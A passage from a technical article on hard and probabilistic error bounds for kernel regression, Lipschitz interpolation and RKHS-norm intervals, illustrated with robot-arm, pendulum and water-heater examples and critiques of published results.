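| 1 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.32 |

All rows have L = 1 and Lₚ = 2. The bound is nearly as tight as possible at h = 0.1, but at h = 1 it is valid and useless. Its tightness depends on the product Lₚ·h, so the theorem works well when the density changes little over one bandwidth.

More inputs make the mismatch worse. If every coordinate has the same h and Lₚ, the general theorem gives

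d·B·[(1 + erf a)/(1 − erf a)]^(d − 1),

where d is the number of inputs and B is the one-dimensional bound. The ratio in brackets is 1 for a flat density, so the bound just grows in proportion to d. For a = 0.3 the ratio is nearly 2, so the bound almost doubles with each new input on top of the factor d. It is 4.8 for three inputs and about 1,900 for ten. The function |x₁| + … + |x_d| under a Laplace density in each coordinate has a true bias of 0.42 and 1.4 in these two cases.

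### The simulations

Tosatto and colleagues tested the bound on five one-dimensional problems. For each problem, they approximated unlimited data by averaging the predictions of 100 models, each trained on 100,000 noisy readings.

| Regression function | L | Input density | Lₚ | Kernel | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(x² + 1) | 1 | Cauchy | 1 | Gaussian | 0.1 |
| log x | 1 | Pareto | 2 | Gaussian | 0.2 |
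| log cosh(60x)/60 | 1 | Laplace | 2 | Gaussian | 0.3 |
| sin 5x | 5 | Pareto | 2 | triangle | 0.3 |
| sin 5x | 5 | uniform on (−2, 2) | 0 | box | 0.4 |

The bound lay above the measured bias in all five cases. Rosenblatt's formula was usually closer, helped by using the exact derivatives of f and p, but it does not bound the bias. The authors describe their bound as tight in most places, but its tightness depends on the case. For the Laplace problem at x = 0, the theorem gives 0.41 and the true bias is 0.13. For the uniform problem, using L alone gives a bound of 5 × 0.4/2 = 1.0, while the true bias at a peak of the sine is 0.55.

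For the sine problems, the paper also makes the small error of listing M = 1 for sin 5x. The theorem defines M as the largest difference between two values, which is 2 for a sine. In the uniform problem, M = 1 would give a bound of 0.75, still above the true 0.55, so the error is harmless there.

To study the effect of dimension, they used the sum of the coordinates as the regression function, a normal input density and a million samples per model. They report that the bias grows about linearly with dimension at x = 0 and exponentially at x = 0.75, where the data are sparser. The exponential growth must come from the bound, because the function, kernel and density all split by coordinate. With unlimited data, the true bias is therefore exactly d times the bias in one coordinate, and at x = 0 it is zero by symmetry. The test is also slightly outside the theorem, since the function is unbounded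 and the normal density has no log-Lipschitz constant on the whole line. The proof still holds, because it needs a limit on how fast the density falls only in the denominator, where the integral can be taken over a finite interval.

The most realistic test is a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The model predicts the pendulum's next state from its angle, its angular speed and the motor's force. Tosatto and colleagues trained 100 models on 50,000 simulated samples each, with inputs spread evenly over their ranges, a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.2 for every input. They compared the average prediction with the truth for a pendulum at rest with the motor off, at angles around the full circle. The bound stayed above the bias, which was low except near the ends of the range of angles, where they found the bound overly pessimistic.

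The theorem does not require the bound to be that pessimistic at the edge. For a flat density, the version without M gives the same value at an edge as in the middle. If the plotted curve uses the version with M, the excess probably comes from integrating the kernel over everything outside G, including the space past the edge, where there are no data. At the edge, half of the kernel lies in that space, which adds the full range M to the bound. Leaving out the empty space would remove the excess.

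The pendulum test falls short of a hard bound in another way. The simulator's dynamics do not give a value for L, so Tosatto and colleagues used the steepest slope between any two samples in the dataset. With noise-free data, this slope is only a lower bound on L, so the curve in this test is an estimate of the bound.

### Use in reinforcement learning

The authors' own application is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act. Tosatto, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *A Nonparametric Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, which may come from a human or another controller. They estimate the reward with Nadaraya-Watson regression and the next state with a related kernel method. From these they calculate a value function, which is the total reward the agent can expect from each state, with rewards t steps ahead discounted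 by γᵗ. Their bound on the bias of this value function is

|bias of the value| ≤ [A + γ·L_V·Σ hₖ/√(2π)] / (1 − γ),

where A is the weak Lipschitz bound applied to the reward, L_V is a Lipschitz constant of the estimated value function, and the sum runs over the bandwidths hₖ of the next-state estimate.

Both terms of the bound are too small by a factor of two. The paper uses the kernel exp(−u²/2), for which the average distance of a reading under a flat density is √(2/π)·h, or 0.80h. The formula for A gives 0.40h, and the bias when estimating |x| at 0 exceeds it. The next-state term loses the same factor because the supplement doubles an integral on one line and drops the doubling on the next. The preprint of the original theorem by Tosatto and colleagues uses the same kernel and has the right value for a flat density. *Batch Reinforcement Learning with a Nonparametric Off-Policy Policy Gradient*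 by Tosatto, Carvalho and Peters (2020) contains both mistakes. Doubling the whole right-hand side corrects them.

Even when correct, the bound is loose for control, because dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors of all future steps. With γ = 0.99, L_V = 1, and one state variable with a bandwidth of 0.2, the next-state term alone allows an error of 15.8. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −100 and 100.

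The policy-gradient papers suggest that the bound suits learning from another controller's data because it does not depend directly on how that controller sampled the states. It does depend on Lₚ, and the table above shows how strongly once Lₚ·h is no longer small. The papers use the bound only to show that the bias vanishes as the bandwidths shrink, and the algorithm never computes it. Cross-validation sets the bandwidth by picking the value that best predicts held-out data. The longer paper studies the error with finite data only by experiment.

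### One dataset and one model

Because the theorem bounds only the bias, the error of a single trained model can exceed its limit. The arm's two readings were 8.0 mm at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg. If the arm now picks up 1.8 kg, the model with h = 0.3 kg predicts 11.0 mm, because nearly all the kernel weight falls on the nearer reading. The true sag can be as much as 13.9 mm, since the reading at 1.5 kg may be 0.5 mm too low and the sag may rise by another 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 mm over the remaining 0.3 kg. The error would then be 2.9 mm. If the engineers had drawn the loads evenly from a wide range, the theorem would still correctly limit the bias to 1.35 mm, because that limit applies to a model with unlimited readings around 1.8 kg.

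In the pendulum test this gap is wide because the 50,000 samples are sparse when spread over three inputs. At a point away from the edges, their kernel weights add up to about 5.5 on average, on a scale where a sample exactly at the point has weight 1. Single models can therefore vary widely around their average. Tosatto and colleagues list a finite-sample analysis as future work.

Under bounded noise the missing step takes two lines. Let wᵢ be the weight of reading i divided by the sum of all weights, so that the wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Substituting yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ into the estimator gives

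f̂(x) − f(x) = Σ wᵢ·[f(xᵢ) − f(x)] + Σ wᵢ·εᵢ.

The weak Lipschitz condition limits each bracket by L·|x − xᵢ|, and bounded noise limits each εᵢ by ε̄. Therefore

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ L·Σ wᵢ·|x − xᵢ| + ε̄.

The error of this model is at most L times the weighted average distance to the data, plus the noise limit ε̄. The proof requires at least one reading with positive weight and justified values of L and ε̄. It makes no further assumptions about the input density, the number of readings, their independence or the average of the noise. At 1.8 kg the weighted average distance is 0.30 kg, so the bound is 8 × 0.30 + 0.5 = 2.9 mm, which equals the error found above.

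As the data become dense, the weighted average distance approaches the ratio of integrals that the theorem bounds. For evenly spread loads, this gives 1.35 mm plus the 0.5 mm of noise. In effect, the theorem predicts the average distance from Lₚ alone, before any data exist, which is useful for choosing a bandwidth and deciding where to measure. Once the data exist, one can calculate the distance, so there is no reason to predict it. In the Laplace example, the calculated distance would be 0.14 instead of 0.41, and Lₚ would no longer be needed.

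The bandwidth with the smallest hard bound is usually much smaller than the one cross-validation would choose. Statisticians average over a neighbourhood because independent errors cancel, but in this bound the noise term stays at ε̄ however many readings the estimator averages, since they might all be off in the same direction. A wider bandwidth only increases the average distance. At 1.1 kg, h = 0.3 gives a bound of 8 × 0.148 + 0.5 = 1.7 mm, while a bandwidth near zero, which copies the nearest reading, gives 8 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.3 mm.

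To get the benefit of averaging, one has to assume something about how the noise behaves. Kowalczyk, Wachel and Rojas (2024), in *Kernel-based learning with guarantees for multi-agent applications*, start from the same split into distance and noise. They use a kernel that is zero beyond one bandwidth, so no reading that counts is farther away than h, and the distance term is at most L·h. For the noise they assume light tails and a mean of zero given everything observed earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ the error at x is then at most

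L·h + 2σ·√(ln(√(1 + κ)/δ)/κ),

where σ is the scale of the noise and κ, which must exceed 1 in this formula, is the sum of the kernel weights. With a box kernel κ is simply the number of readings within one bandwidth.

The arm's noise limit of 0.5 mm corresponds to σ = 0.5 mm if the noise also averages to zero. For δ = 0.001, the noise term is then 0.30 mm with 100 readings nearby and 0.10 mm with 1,000. With fewer than about 35, the noise term exceeds 0.5 mm, so the hard bound is smaller as well as safer.

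Kowalczyk and colleagues apply their bound to a network of agents that each observe part of a region. Each agent sends its neighbours the two sums in the Nadaraya-Watson formula. Adding these up gives the same prediction and guarantee as pooling the raw data. They simulated 25 agents over 5,000 time steps. The hard bound would work in the same network if each agent also sent its weighted sum of distances.

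*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* uses this split too, for a controller that learns to read its position from camera images. The paper already assumes that the training sensor's noise has a known limit, but it also assumes zero-mean noise and derives a probabilistic bound that shrinks with more data. Replacing the noise term in that bound with the sensor's limit would give a hard bound at any image with training data nearby. Extending the hard bound to all images requires dense data everywhere, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Placing a reading within 0.1 of every point in each coordinate takes 5 readings for a unit interval, 125 for a unit cube, and 15,625 for a six-dimensional unit cube.

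Recent work on safe learning uses the estimator mainly because it needs little computation, and its guarantees are also probabilistic. CoLSAFE, the algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), tunes a controller by experiment. It uses a bound on the Nadaraya-Watson error to try only settings that satisfy every safety constraint with high probability. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the estimator in the same way to learn a policy. Both papers choose kernels that are zero beyond one bandwidth, so the distance term is at most L·h.

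All of these bounds, hard or probabilistic, depend on where the engineers took the readings but not on the values they measured. At 1.1 kg, the readings of 8.0 and 11.0 mm restrict the sag to between 7.3 and 9.3 mm. The model's prediction of 8.5 mm is therefore at most 1.2 mm off, although the formula allows 1.7 mm. A prediction of 8.3 mm would be at most 1.0 mm off.

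## Worst-case intervals from a Lipschitz constant and bounded noise

The worst-case interval depends on both the positions of the readings and their measured values. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and the noise is at most ε̄, a simple formula gives the interval, and no method can get a narrower one from the same assumptions.

### The two edges

As in the example of the arm picking up 1.25 kg, each reading yᵢ limits the true value at x on both sides:

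yᵢ − ε̄ − L·|x − xᵢ| ≤ f(x) ≤ yᵢ + ε̄ + L·|x − xᵢ|.

The tightest of these limits form the edges of the interval:

upper(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + ε̄ + L·|x − xᵢ|),

lower(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − ε̄ − L·|x − xᵢ|).

On a graph with one input, each reading gives a V-shaped upper bound above it and an inverted-V lower bound below it. The upper end of the interval at x is the height of the lowest V there.

This formula goes by three names: set membership identification, Lipschitz interpolation and kinky inference. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) treat them as one method in *Lipschitz Interpolation*. Control engineers use the name set membership identification, which refers to the set of all functions that agree with the data and the assumptions. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, derived the formula for functions whose gradient norm is at most L, and let the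 noise bound differ between readings. Beliakov (2005), in *Interpolation of Lipschitz functions*, developed an efficient algorithm for what is now called Lipschitz interpolation. *Convergence guarantees for adaptive model predictive control with kinky inference* (2023) traces kinky inference to work by Calliess in 2014.

*Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) uses a more general condition, Hölder continuity, which replaces the distance |x − x′| with |x − x′|^α, where α is at most 1. This admits functions such as √x, which has no Lipschitz constant because it is infinitely steep at zero. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) derives the formula again, with separate limits for positive and negative noise, and uses it to construct controllers.

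### Two readings, then a third

Suppose the readings are 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.6 at x = 1, with L = 2 and ε̄ = 0.1. At x = 0.5, the left reading limits the function value to between 1.0 − 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.1 and 1.0 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 2.1. The right reading limits it to between 0.5 and 2.7. Both limits hold, so the value lies in [0.5, 2.1], and predicting the midpoint, 1.3, gives a hard error bound of 0.8.

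The Nadaraya-Watson estimator also predicts 1.3 here, because the two readings are equally far away. Its own formula gives a bound of 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 whatever the readings are. The interval is narrower because the function has to use up some of its allowed slope in getting from 1.0 to 1.6. Halfway between two readings y₁ and y₂ that are a distance Δ apart, the half-width is

ε̄ + L·Δ/2 − |y₂ − y₁|/2,

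provided that no other reading tightens it. If the second reading were 3.2, the half-width would be zero, since only a straight line of slope 2 could fit. Above 3.2 the edges would cross, which would mean that one of the assumptions is false.

Now add a third reading, 1.2 at x = 0.5.

| x | Interval from two readings | Half-width | Interval from three readings | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
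| 0.25 | [0.4, 1.6] | 0.6 | [0.6, 1.6] | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | [0.5, 2.1] | 0.8 | [1.1, 1.3] | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | [1.0, 2.2] | 0.6 | [1.0, 1.8] | 0.4 |

At x = 0.25 the new reading raises the lower edge from 0.4 to 0.6, but the reading at 0 still sets the upper edge, so the hard bound falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. The bound falls more at x = 0.75 because the readings rise more steeply on that side.

### Why no method can do better

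If at least one allowed function fits the data, then the upper edge is also an allowed function that fits. It is the minimum of functions that never change faster than L, so it never changes faster than L either. At xᵢ it is at most yᵢ + ε̄, because reading i contributes that value to the minimum, and at least yᵢ − ε̄, because it lies on or above the function that fits. The upper edge is therefore within ε̄ of every reading, so noise could account for the difference. The same argument works for the lower edge and for any weighted average of the two edges, so for each value in the interval, some allowed function that fits the data passes through it.

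A narrower interval leaves out at least one of these values. If the true function takes an omitted value, the interval is wrong, and the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

At a single input the midpoint is therefore the best prediction, and its error is at most half the interval's width, as in the arm example. Milanese and Novara prove that the midpoint also minimises the guaranteed error over a whole region of inputs, measured by either the largest error or an average. They allow only differentiable functions, which excludes the edges themselves because they have corners, but allowed functions come arbitrarily close to the edges, so the result is the same.

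The midpoint of the interval has the smallest worst-case error for the given dataset. In approximation theory, a method often only has to do best on the least helpful dataset, and Milanese and Novara warn that such a method can be far from the best on a particular one. One such method predicts the value of the nearest reading. Its error is at most L times the distance to that reading plus ε̄, and no method can guarantee a smaller error when all the readings are equal. But if L = 2, ε̄ = 0.1, and the readings are 1.0 at x = 0 and 3.2 at x = 1, it predicts 1.0 at x = 0.25, where the only function that fits has the value 1.6.

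### Smooth models with a hard bound

With the two original readings, the midpoint stays flat at 1.0 until x = 0.35, climbs at the maximum slope to 1.6 at x = 0.65, and is flat again after that. These corners are a nuisance for a predictive controller, which plans ahead by adjusting its commands step by step to lower a cost and needs the slope of the model to do so. Maddalena and Jones (2020), in *Learning Non-Parametric Models with Guarantees*, therefore fit a smooth model and take its hard bound from the interval. For any model f̂,

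|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ max(upper(x) − f̂(x), f̂(x) − lower(x)),

which equals the half-width plus the distance between f̂(x) and the midpoint. It doesn't matter how anyone trained f̂, so a neural network can get a hard bound in this way too.

Smooth Lipschitz Regression builds f̂ as a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one at each reading plus some extra ones. An optimiser chooses the weights so that f̂ passes within ε̄ of every reading and the norm of its gradient is at most L at many randomly chosen inputs. The optimiser checks the gradient only at those inputs, so the guarantee elsewhere is probabilistic. With high confidence, the gradient norm exceeds L on at most a chosen fraction of the input region. The hard bound does not depend on this guarantee, because it uses the slope limit on f, not the slope of f̂.

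The test used a simulated unicycle robot, with 300 noisy samples and a noise limit of 0.03. The inputs were the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and its two commands. Separate models predicted the next value of each coordinate and of the heading. On 100,000 test points, the root mean square errors were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.24 for the midpoint models and 0.028, 0.034 and 0.044 for the smooth models. The smooth models' hard bounds were 13% to 20% larger on average than those of the midpoint models. A predictive controller took 3.9 seconds per step with the midpoint models and 0.29 seconds with the smooth ones.

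The midpoint had a smaller hard bound than the smooth model but was five to seven times less accurate. It is designed for functions that may zigzag at the maximum slope between readings, whereas the unicycle's equations are smooth, containing only sines, cosines and sums. A designer who expects a smooth function can use a smooth model for the predictions and accept a slightly larger hard bound.

### How many readings a guaranteed error needs

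An engineer may want to know, before measuring anything, how many readings will guarantee a given error. Without noise, Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, gives the best guaranteed error as L times the largest distance from any input to its nearest reading. The worst case is again when all readings are equal, because the interval's edges then move apart at the full slope in both directions.

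Suppose L = 1, the target error is 0.05, and each input has d coordinates ranging from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). Every input must then lie within 0.05 of a reading. Each reading covers a cube with sides of 0.1 and a volume of 0.1^d, so at least 10^d readings are necessary. A grid with one reading at the center of each cube uses exactly that many.

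| Number of inputs | Readings needed | Time at one reading per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 116 days |

An arm with six joints and a variable load has seven inputs. Halving the target error or doubling L multiplies the number of readings needed by 2^d, which is 128 for this arm. Noise increases the number further because it uses up part of the allowed error. With ε̄ = 0.025, each reading covers only half the distance it would without noise, and the count is 20^d. If ε̄ exceeds 0.05, no number of readings can guarantee the target in advance. For example, if every reading is 0, the constant functions ε̄ and −ε̄ both fit, and any prediction is off by at least ε̄ for one of them.

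Smoother functions need fewer readings for the same error. For noise-free readings at random inputs, Bauer, Devroye and colleagues (2017) construct an estimate whose largest error shrinks like (ln n/n)^(p/d), and they show that this rate is optimal. Here p is the function's smoothness, where p = 1 corresponds to a Lipschitz constant and p = 2 roughly to a limit on the curvature. With seven inputs, halving the error takes about 11 times as many readings when p = 2, compared with 128 times as many when p = 1. A hard bound based on this result would also need a justified limit on the curvature.

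### When the noise is random but bounded

If the noise is random and sometimes comes close to its limits, the interval can become much narrower than 2ε̄. A reading with noise near −ε̄ places the upper limit just above the true value, and one with noise near +ε̄ places the lower limit just below it.

Suppose engineers take 100 readings of the arm's sag at one posture, with independent noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 mm. The highest and lowest readings confine the true sag to an interval with an average half-width of about 0.01 mm. Averaging the same readings gives a probabilistic interval of ±0.095 mm, with a one in 1,000 chance of missing the true value. The worst-case interval is about nine times narrower, and it is certain to contain the true value as long as the noise limit is right.

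If the noise instead has a normal distribution cut off at 0.5 mm (three standard deviations), few readings come near the limits. After 100 readings, the average half-width is about 0.10 mm, and the interval from averaging is ±0.054 mm.

Huang and colleagues prove how fast the midpoint converges. They assume that the probability of the noise being within t of either limit is at least proportional to t^η for small t. Evenly spread noise has η = 1. The sum of two independent, evenly spread errors of the same size has η = 2, and the sum of three has η = 3. For a Lipschitz function with d inputs and random sampling, the largest error shrinks at least as fast as

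(ln n/n)^(1/(d + η)).

For methods that average, the corresponding exponent is 1/(d + 2), and Huang and colleagues cite a proof that bounded noise does not improve it for the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. With enough readings, the midpoint should therefore be more accurate than an averaging method when η is below 2 and less accurate when η is above 2. The advantage is modest when there are many inputs. With seven inputs, halving the error takes about 256 times as many readings for the midpoint under evenly spread noise, and 512 times as many for an averaging method.

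The edges converge at the same rate as the midpoint only if the assumed noise limit is exact. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the noise lies within ±0.5 but the assumed limit is 0.7, so the upper edge stays at least 0.2 above the truth and the lower edge at least 0.2 below it, however many readings there are. The midpoint is unaffected because averaging the two edges cancels ε̄. Similarly, if a tracker always reads 0.4 mm too high and the assumed limit is 0.5 mm, the interval's half-width can't fall below 0.5 mm. The interval remains valid in both cases.

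Recent work finds the same advantage in models with a fixed form. *System Identification Under Bounded Noise* (2025) considers linear systems with independent random noise. After T time steps, the error of set membership estimates is of order 1/T, the best possible rate, while the error of ordinary least squares shrinks only as 1/√T. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) extends the faster rate to bilinear systems, in which the commands multiply the state.

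These guarantees do not carry over to unbounded noise. With Gaussian noise, the largest error in the data grows without bound as readings accumulate, and Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, point out that a model that passes through every reading is at least that far off somewhere. They average nearby readings and then take the midpoint between the edges. The result converges at every input, but only with high probability. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, likewise construct set membership estimates for unbounded noise that contain the true parameters with high probability.

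### Narrowing the intervals

The main objection to these intervals is that they are too wide to use. Few robots have ten million readings, and with fewer, the hard bound can exceed any error engineers would tolerate. The interval is already the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow, so narrowing it requires more data or stronger assumptions.

Milanese and Novara address this by fitting any approximate model f_a, applying the interval formula to the remainder f − f_a, and adding f_a back. If f_a is a good approximation, the remainder has a much smaller Lipschitz constant than f.

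Milanese and Novara tried this on a real water heater, in which a controlled voltage heats a volume of water. The data were 3,000 samples of temperature and voltage, taken every three seconds. The models predicted the next temperature from the last two temperatures and two earlier voltages. They built the models from the first 2,000 samples and tested them on the other 1,000, feeding each model its own earlier predictions.

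| Model | Root mean square error (°C) |
|---|---|
| Neural network plus midpoint of the remainder | 0.70 |
| Neural network alone | 0.80 |
| Just-in-time model from an earlier study | 0.89 |
| Midpoint alone | 0.96 |
| Fuzzy model from an earlier study | 1.02 |

Subtracting the network lowered the assumed slope limit from 2.7 to 0.07, although the two figures use different scalings of the inputs. The noise limits were generous. For the midpoint alone, the limit was the sensor's accuracy of 0.5 °C plus 3% of the temperature, or 1.7 °C at 40 °C. For the remainder, it was 0.5 °C plus 85% of the remainder itself. These percentages were chosen by tuning the predictions, and the paper reports prediction accuracy but not the width of the intervals. The experiment therefore supports using the midpoint for prediction but gives little evidence of how useful the hard bounds were.

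Another of their tests shows that a model can predict well and still have an invalid error bound. They simulated a mass on a spring with a damper, subtracted a linear model, and assumed that the remainder had a slope of at most 0.0024. The corrected model had a simulation error of 0.091, against 0.262 for the best neural network. But the simulated equation contains the term 0.047·tanh(3u), where u is the applied force, which ranges from −1 to 1. The slope of this term is 0.141 at zero force and 0.0014 at full force, so no linear model can have a slope within 0.0024 of both. The true function was outside the allowed set, which means the interval was not a hard bound.

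Local slope limits have a similar weakness if they come from the data. The software in Beliakov's 2026 paper can estimate a separate limit around each reading, starting with the slope to its nearest neighbour. For noise-free readings of 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.6 at x = 1, that slope is 0.6. The interval's upper and lower edges are then both 1.3 at x = 0.5, so it has no width. This is a sensible way to predict, but it gives no bound. A physically justified local limit does help. If the engineers in the earlier example, with ε̄ = 0.1, can show that the slope is at most 1 between 0 and 0.5, the half-width at x = 0.25 from the two original readings falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Such limits are hard to justify, and Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, counts the need to know even a single L in advance among the method's main practical drawbacks.

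Taking readings where the agent works also helps. An arm that repeats one motion follows a line through its seven-dimensional input space. If the line has length 2, every point on it is within 0.05 of one of 20 evenly spaced readings. With L = 1 and no noise, the error on the line is then at most 0.05, a guarantee that would take ten million readings over the whole space. If a push moves the arm 0.05 off the line, the hard bound grows to at most 0.1. A larger push loosens it further, but the controller can calculate the new bound and slow down. Huang and colleagues prove a related result for systems whose outputs become their next inputs. With random bounded noise, the expected error at the next state shrinks to zero even if the system never visits most of the space. *Design of experiments for nonlinear system identification* (Karimshoushtari and Novara, 2020) uses set membership to choose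 which measurements to make.

Known physics can also replace data. If f can only increase with x, as sag normally does with load, its value between two measured points must lie between the two readings, to within the noise bound. In the example with readings of 1.0 and 1.6, this narrows the interval at x = 0.5 from [0.5, 2.1] to [0.9, 1.7] and halves the hard bound to 0.4. For the arm's readings of 8.0 mm at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg, the interval at 1.25 kg doesn't change, because the sag rises so steeply that the slope limit is already the tighter restriction.

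Known physics can also reduce the number of inputs. On a flat floor, a unicycle's displacement doesn't depend on its position, so a model of the displacement needs only three inputs (the heading and the two commands) instead of five. The count in the table then falls from 100,000 readings to 1,000.

*Convex computation of cost bounds for data-driven nonlinear optimal control* (2026) assumes still more, namely that the system's equations are polynomial and that the only unknown is how strongly the commands act in each state. The method uses data and a Lipschitz constant for this unknown to calculate a certified lower bound on the cost that any controller could achieve. The constant that governs how fast this bound converges still grows in proportion to the assumed Lipschitz constant, so assuming a value twice as high as necessary doubles it.

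## Worst-case intervals from a limit on the function's complexity

If engineers have good reason to think that an arm's sag varies smoothly with load, they can limit the function-space norm instead of the slope. This rules out the zigzags that make Lipschitz intervals wide, so the interval is often much narrower.

### Kernels and the norm

A kernel here is a function k(x, x′) that compares two inputs and is largest when they are close together. The examples below use k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²), which equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.78 at distance 0.5 and 0.02 at distance 2. Gaussian processes use the same kernels, but nothing in this section has to be random.

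With x′ fixed, the kernel is a smooth bump centred on x′. Adding up bumps with centres xᵢ and weights αᵢ gives functions of the form f(x) = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x). These sums, together with the limits of sequences of them, make up the kernel's function space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. If g is another such sum, with centres zⱼ and weights βⱼ, the inner product of f and g is

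⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ),

and the norm of f is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩. The kernel must be positive definite, which ensures that ⟨f, f⟩ is never negative.

If g is a single bump with weight 1 centred on x, the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ is f(x). This is the reproducing property that gives the space its name. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |⟨f, g⟩| ≤ ‖f‖·‖g‖, so a limit on the norm, ‖f‖ ≤ Γ, also limits the function's values. For this kernel, |f(x)| ≤ Γ everywhere. Applying the inequality to the difference between two neighbouring bumps shows that the slope is at most √2·Γ.

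The norm measures complexity because it grows when a function has to change a lot over a short distance. Among all functions that take the values y at given inputs, the smallest squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of kernel values between those inputs. For two inputs 0.5 apart, this gives:

| Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Smallest norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |
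| 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.41 |

If Γ = 1, only the top row is possible.

Belonging to the space is a strong condition. Every member of this kernel's space approaches zero far from the origin and is so smooth that its values on any interval determine it everywhere. No member can match a nonzero straight line even on a short interval, because it would then have to match the line everywhere. In effect, the line's norm is infinite. However, members can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region. If some member with norm at most Γ stays within η of the true function, the bounds below still hold after adding η to both the noise limit and the final result.

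### The bound without noise

Suppose that the readings are exact, and let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all of them. With k(x) again listing the kernel values between x and the training inputs, s(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y. The power function is

P(x) = √(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)).

It is zero at every reading and grows with distance from the data. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove that

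|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

They describe this result as known, but not widely. A short proof starts from the difference g = f − s, which is zero at every reading.

1. Since s is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the readings, the reproducing property gives ⟨g, s⟩ = Σ αᵢg(xᵢ) = 0. The functions g and s are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g‖², and hence ‖g‖² ≤ Γ² − ‖s‖².
2. The value g(x) is the inner product of g with a bump centred on x. Subtracting any combination of bumps centred on the readings from that bump doesn't change the inner product, because g is zero there. With the best combination, the remainder has norm P(x), so Cauchy-Schwarz gives |g(x)| ≤ P(x)·‖g‖.

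Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. On each side, some allowed function reaches it, so no method can narrow this worst-case interval without further assumptions.

With one exact observation, f(0) = 0.8, and Γ = 1, K is the number 1, ‖s‖² is 0.64, and the square root in the bound is √0.36 = 0.6. At x = 0.5, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.7788 = 0.623 and the power function is √(1 − 0.7788²) = 0.627. The hard bound is 0.627 × 0.6 = 0.376, so the true value lies between 0.247 and 0.999.

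| x | Prediction | P(x) | Hard bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.752 | 0.343 | 0.206 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.376 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.930 | 0.558 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

The slope limit alone, √2 for Γ = 1, would give a bound of 0.71 at x = 0.5. Far from the observation, the bound levels off at 0.6, whereas Γ alone would allow any value from −1 to 1. This is because reaching 0.8 at x = 0 requires 0.64 of the function's allowed squared norm of 1, which leaves at most 0.36 for the rest of the function. An observation of 1.0 would require the full squared norm, and only one function would fit it.

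Additional data narrow these intervals faster than they narrow intervals based on a Lipschitz constant. Halfway between two exact readings, P is 0.336 when the readings are 1 apart, 0.088 when they are 0.5 apart and 0.022 when they are 0.25 apart. Halving the spacing therefore divides P by about four, but only halves the worst-case Lipschitz bound.

The bound is sensitive to Γ. Raising Γ from 1 to 2 triples the bound at x = 0.5 in the example to 1.15. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that a concrete limit like Γ is rarely available in practice.

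### Bounded noise

A function that passes through every noisy reading also fits the noise. Kernel ridge regression instead picks the function f̂ that minimises Σ(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² + λ‖f̂‖², where a larger λ gives a smoother function. The solution is f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, which is also the mean of a Gaussian process with noise variance λ. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) examines many such equivalences between probabilistic and non-probabilistic uses of kernels.

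With noise of at most ε̄, Maddalena and colleagues bound the error of f̂ by going from the true function to the model in stages. The curve s̃ passes through the noisy readings, and the curve s passes through the unknown true values at the same inputs. The bound adds up the largest possible gaps between neighbouring curves:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(Γ² − m) + ε̄·Σ|wᵢ| + |s̃(x) − f̂(x)|.

Here m, the smallest squared norm of any function within ε̄ of every reading, replaces the unknown ‖s‖², and w = K⁻¹k(x) lists the weights of the readings in s̃(x). The table shows the terms for a prediction at x = 0.5 from a single reading of 0.8 at x = 0, with ε̄ = 0.1, Γ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

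| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
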